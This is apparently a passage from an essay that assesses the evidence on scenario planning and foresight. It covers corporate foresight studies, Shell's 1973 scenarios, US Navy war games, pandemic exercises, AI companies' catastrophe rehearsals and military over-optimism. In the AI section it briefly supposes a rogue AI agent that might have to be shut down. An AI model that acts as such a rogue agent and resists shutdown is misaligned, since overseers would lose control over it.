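Seven years later, Rohrbeck and Kum found profit figures for 70 of the companies. The vigilant ones had average profitability of 16 per cent, compared with 12 per cent overall. Those with too little or too much foresight averaged about 9 or 10 per cent. Vigilant companies made up 63 per cent of the most profitable fifth in their industries and 24 per cent of the least profitable fifth.

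These differences are large, but foresight may not have caused them. In 2008 the most profitable companies were less prepared on average than the least profitable. Companies at the bottom of a ranking tend to rise by chance, and those at the top tend to fall. So chance could explain much of another finding, that 40 per cent of vigilant companies moved into a higher profit group by 2015 but only 9 per cent of the others did. Chance cannot easily explain why the vigilant companies finished ahead, because chance alone would have brought both groups to about the same average.

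Better management could explain that, since a well-run company may be good at both foresight and making money. The scoring could also explain it. A company in the most complex or volatile markets needed a foresight score of four to count as vigilant, and only 2 per cent of companies had one. Nearly all companies in such markets therefore counted as unprepared, and it may be harder to make money there. Rohrbeck and Kum did not control for earlier profits. They also treated any difference above 15 per cent as significant, without calculating how often chance would produce one. The World Economic Forum (2023) presents the study as having measured the impact of foresight, which this design cannot do.

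Later research has not settled the question. Wach, Schwarz and von Held surveyed 147 senior managers for *Corporate foresight for the benefit of corporates' innovation climate* (2025). Companies that were good at noticing changes and exploring their consequences had a better climate for innovation, but training managers in these skills helped only where the company was weak at exploring consequences. The survey cannot easily show whether foresight makes companies inventive or inventive companies are more interested in foresight. *The impact of strategic foresight on innovation* (2025), a review of 46 articles, calls the existing research inconsistent.

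### What scenarios do to experts' choices

Experiments can test the narrower question of whether a planning exercise changes what people decide. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on scenario planning, all with students. Scenarios made people less confident in their forecasts in one experiment and more confident in another.

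Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day expert workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments in roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. The participants included freight executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice. In the first two workshops, each expert judged the investments before seeing any scenarios, again after working through one, and again after seeing all of them.

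A scenario workshop at a state transport department hardly changed experts' overall confidence. They made 158 of 343 judgements with the highest confidence before the workshop and 157 afterwards. But confidence changed in more than half of the individual judgements, rising in some and falling in others. Scenarios therefore don't reliably reduce overconfidence.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to pay for specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a kind of infrastructure without choosing projects yet. The experts picked the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent of the time afterwards.

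This is some evidence that scenarios make people more willing to keep their options open. But the experiment had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent although they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. The experiment also could not show whether the flexible choices were better. For example, if a region will need a new rail line in any future, leaving the money uncommitted only delays the line.

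The content of a scenario also influenced the experts. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable to it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all investments. The people who write the scenarios therefore have some influence over the advice, which matters when they leave out a future such as early take-off.

Outside experiments, many organisations produce scenarios and then make little use of them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the exercise as a formality, and only some showed that it had changed their investments or how they managed risk. A European Environment Agency review of 52 pieces of research notes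 that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if they are irrelevant or lack support from key people.

Scenarios can also have an effect after leaders reject them. Chermack and colleagues describe three futures for human spaceflight that planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center developed, one of which had the centre working with commercial and foreign partners. The centre's leaders dismissed these futures at a retreat in 2006, and many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The centre nevertheless formed partnerships with industry over the following years, and in 2020 a private company carried NASA astronauts into orbit. This account comes from a study by a NASA insider. The centre might also have changed direction without the scenarios, because NASA began paying companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006.

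### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell. Phadnis and colleagues repeat the usual account of Shell's success without testing it. They report that by 1981, 38 per cent of America's thousand largest companies said they used scenario planning.

In the early 1970s most of the oil industry expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, pointed out that some producing countries were earning more than they could easily spend and had little reason to keep raising output. In 1972 his team presented scenarios to Shell's managers, arguing that the expected future would require several "miracles" and describing other futures in which supply fell short and prices jumped. In October 1973, during a war with Israel, Arab producers cut output and stopped selling oil to the United States. By January the price had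 roughly quadrupled.

In 1985, Wack described in the *Harvard Business Review* how the scenarios had helped Shell's managers understand the crisis and adapt faster than their rivals. Popular accounts go further and credit the scenarios with turning Shell from one of the weakest oil companies into one of the strongest.

Wack's team described a price shock beforehand, but what Shell did differently as a result is disputed. The main account comes from Wack, who ran the exercise. Shell also had other advantages. In 1971, for example, it found the large Brent field in the North Sea, which became much more valuable when prices rose.

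Shell also made some poor investments in these years. In 1973 it bought into General Atomic, an American company whose customers soon cancelled their orders for its nuclear reactors. In 1976 Shell's French subsidiary took delivery of the *Batillus*, one of the largest tankers ever built, which Shell had ordered in 1971, before Wack presented the scenarios. It scrapped the ship less than ten years later. Managers who foresaw expensive oil still did not know which alternatives would succeed, and they could not undo contracts they had already signed.

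Similar success stories are common. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) retells one about a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered a future without Enron and reduced their dependence on it, and the credit union survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. The preparation probably helped, but people rarely write about credit unions that prepared to lose a sponsor and then kept it.

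### Practising for a war with Japan

The US Navy's preparations between the world wars are a stronger case, because officers tested ideas repeatedly and changed the fleet in response. The Naval War College held more than 300 war games, many against "Orange", the code name for Japan. From 1923 to 1940 the navy also held 21 Fleet Problems, large exercises in which parts of the fleet fought mock battles at sea.

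In the 1920s, war games suggested that an aircraft carrier's power depended on how many planes it could launch together. Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the Naval War College, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925. He drilled the crew of the *Langley*, America's first carrier, until it could operate about three times as many planes as before. Games and studies also cast doubt on the plan to rush across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. By the mid-1930s, planners preferred a slower advance that captured island bases along the way, much as the navy did in World War II.

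Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, gave the war games too much credit when he later said they had anticipated everything except Japan's suicide attacks. In August 1942, a Japanese night attack off Savo Island took the crews of four Allied cruisers completely by surprise and sank the ships. In a February 1932 exercise, Admiral Harry Yarnell had launched a mock air raid on Pearl Harbor from two carriers early on a Sunday morning and caught the defenders off guard. The base was no better prepared when Japan launched a real carrier raid on a Sunday morning in December 1941.

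The navy also neglected to test one of its main weapons. The Mark 14 torpedo was expensive, so before the war the navy hardly ever fired one with a live warhead. In combat the torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy did not correct all the faults until late 1943. The same navy, preparing for the same war, had practised with carriers and did well with them. One comparison between the carriers and the torpedo proves little, but it is better evidence than Nimitz's praise because it includes a failure.

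Practice also helps only if commanders accept a bad result. Japanese officers rehearsed the attack on Midway in May 1942. By one Japanese account, the chief umpire overruled a dice roll that would have sunk two Japanese carriers. In the battle a month later, American aircraft sank four. French generals had likewise kept their plan after a bad result in the 1938 Ardennes exercise.

### Crimson Contagion

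From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, travellers returning from China spread a new influenza virus, which infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report in October found that officials did not know which agency was in charge, that money was short and that American factories could not make protective equipment quickly enough. Covid-19 appeared in China two months later. By the spring of 2020, the United States had the same problems in a real pandemic, and about 350,000 Americans died of it that year.

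Officials had little chance to act on that report, because no government can build a mask industry in three months. But they had known about some of the problems for much longer. The national stockpile had given out most of its high-grade masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and Congress and successive administrations had not fully replaced them over the next decade. The exercise correctly identified this shortage. Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016 had a similar result.

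Reeves could change how the *Langley* operated within months because he commanded its aircraft. The health officials who ran Crimson Contagion could write a report but depended on others for money. An exercise is therefore more likely to be worthwhile if someone who controls the budget takes part and agrees beforehand to fix the worst faults by a set date.

### The AI companies' exercises

Curi (October 2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

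The planning includes tests of worst cases but focuses mainly on briefing members of Congress quickly. According to Curi, the executives know that regulation cannot pass now and want to influence the policies that politicians turn to after a disaster. OpenAI confirmed it holds exercises on a range of scenarios and said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The other details come from people Curi does not name.

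Nothing public shows who took part in the exercises, what went wrong or what the companies changed afterwards. The companies may also have rehearsed technical measures, such as shutting down a rogue agent, but the exercises as Curi describes them would mainly help them deal with public anger. Power companies, banks and hospitals would have to restore services, but Curi does not mention any of them taking part. Mengesha's proposed joint exercises would expose this kind of gap.

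### Breaks that did not come as expected

Preparation can also make an organisation worse at its ordinary work. In the mid-1950s the US Army expected its next major war to be nuclear. From 1956 it reorganised its infantry and airborne divisions into "Pentomic" divisions, each with five small battle groups spread out so that one atomic bomb could not destroy them all. Each commander had to control five units, often with inadequate radios, and the groups lacked the strength for a long conventional battle. In the early 1960s the army began replacing the design with one better suited to different kinds of war.

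The army had taken the possibility of a break seriously, but it designed its divisions around one version of that break. It had finished a long conventional war in Korea only in 1953, so planners had good reason to ask how the new divisions would fight without nuclear weapons. But the army also had a financial motive to prepare for nuclear war, because President Eisenhower was spending heavily on nuclear forces and cutting the army, which needed to show that it had a place on a nuclear battlefield.

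The "missile gap" was a false alarm about an opponent. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within about five years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate of deployed Soviet missiles to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably lower still, and the United States was already well ahead.

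The fear of a missile gap helped justify a build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The United States may have bought more than it needed, but the submarines were useful whether the Soviet Union had 10 missiles or 500, because Soviet forces could not easily find and destroy them in a surprise attack. The satellites were a particularly good investment because they showed that the forecast was wrong.

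Military planners have often expected too much of new weapons as well. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a recent article in the Texas National Security Review, gives several American examples. In 1961 an army research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus missile defence system. Its successors produced only one site, which opened in 1975 and closed within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. The navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, and cancelled it in 2021. The barrel wore out too quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

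The article attributes such optimism partly to ordinary errors of judgement and a "can-do" military culture. Competition for money also contributes, because the armed services are rivals and programme managers have a reason to promise too much. The article also cites Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law is a useful warning but a poor planning tool, because it does not specify how long the short run is.

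The article's examples are selective because it looks for weapons that people had called revolutionary. It acknowledges that precision weapons and stealth aircraft were very effective in the 1991 Gulf War. A cancelled programme is not necessarily a mistake. The rail gun cost about $33 million a year, and the navy sensibly ended the experiment when the engineering problems proved too hard.

### Alarm without a plan

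Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that AI may never cause the moderate disaster that some people who worry about it hope will persuade governments to act. Near misses rarely make the news, and jobs may disappear too gradually to cause alarm. Leicht also argues that governments may respond badly if such a disaster does happen. Investigators may not discover until much later that AI was involved in a cyberattack, so politicians would tighten computer security and leave AI models alone. Or the first scandal might be fairly minor, such as a faked video that causes a stock market panic. Legislators would then write laws and take sides on that issue, and would find it harder to change course when a more serious danger appeared.

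Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, describing it as an outdated response to the alarm over Germany in the early 1930s. The comparison doesn't fit the history well, because France approved the main funding three years before Hitler took power. The argument doesn't depend on this example, though, and the Pentomic division is a better one, because the US Army was right that nuclear weapons mattered but adopted a poor design in response.

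Leicht may be too gloomy about improvements to security. Tighter security would be a good response to attacks like those of autumn 2026, even if legislators overlooked the role of AI, though it would do less about the models themselves. Leicht recommends two measures that would help whichever disaster came first: better methods for quickly establishing whether AI contributed to it, and alliances with groups such as trade unions, which may suddenly become influential.

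Waiting for a shock also makes a technology harder to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma does not always hold. Doctors and scientists warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after companies began adding it, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021. The early critics knew a good deal about the danger but had too little power to prevent it. Late control can also succeed. In 1987, governments agreed to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, decades after industry had come to rely on them.

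Collingridge himself favoured decisions that people can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake. For example, a government might license a new technology for five years instead of indefinitely, or keep an older system running alongside it. This approach works for mistakes that people notice in time and can reverse. But a company may not build an expensive factory if its licence could end in five years.

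### Judging a preparation before the event

Preparing for a disruption with a one-in-twenty chance of happening will look like a waste of money nineteen times out of twenty, so planners cannot judge the preparation by whether the disruption came. They can ask beforehand what the preparation would be worth if the disruption did not come, or came in a different form. The missile submarines do well on this test and the Pentomic division does badly, and American officials could have seen both results in the 1950s.

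They can also try a measure on a small scale before paying for all of it. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recommends phased investment and independent reviews, along with experiments by local units. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new defence costs $100 million, has a one-in-ten chance of working, and would be worth $800 million if it did. Paying for it all at once loses $20 million on average. If the first $10 million buys a trial that shows whether the defence works, the government can stop when the trial fails, and the project gains $61 million on average:

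−10 + 0.1 × (800 − 90) = 61

The project still fails nine times out of ten, so a high failure rate does not prove that the money was wasted. But the gain depends on the trial rejecting defences that do not work. If it passes 30 per cent of them, the average gain falls to about $37 million. If the people running the trial pass everything because their jobs depend on the project, the government is back to an average loss of $20 million. This is a good reason to have someone else judge the result.

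These tests are too strict for some measures that are useful only in a rare catastrophe. After the attacks of 2001, the United States stockpiled vaccine against smallpox, a disease that no longer exists outside laboratories. In a normal year the vaccine does almost nothing, but if someone released the virus, it could save an enormous number of lives. Planners have to compare the cost of such a measure with a rough estimate of the danger, and then check regularly that the measure still works.

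Part of that stockpile, a newer smallpox vaccine that the government had helped to develop, also protected against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. But millions of doses had expired, and much of the remaining supply was still in bulk storage in Denmark, so the stockpile had only a few thousand doses ready to use when the outbreak began.
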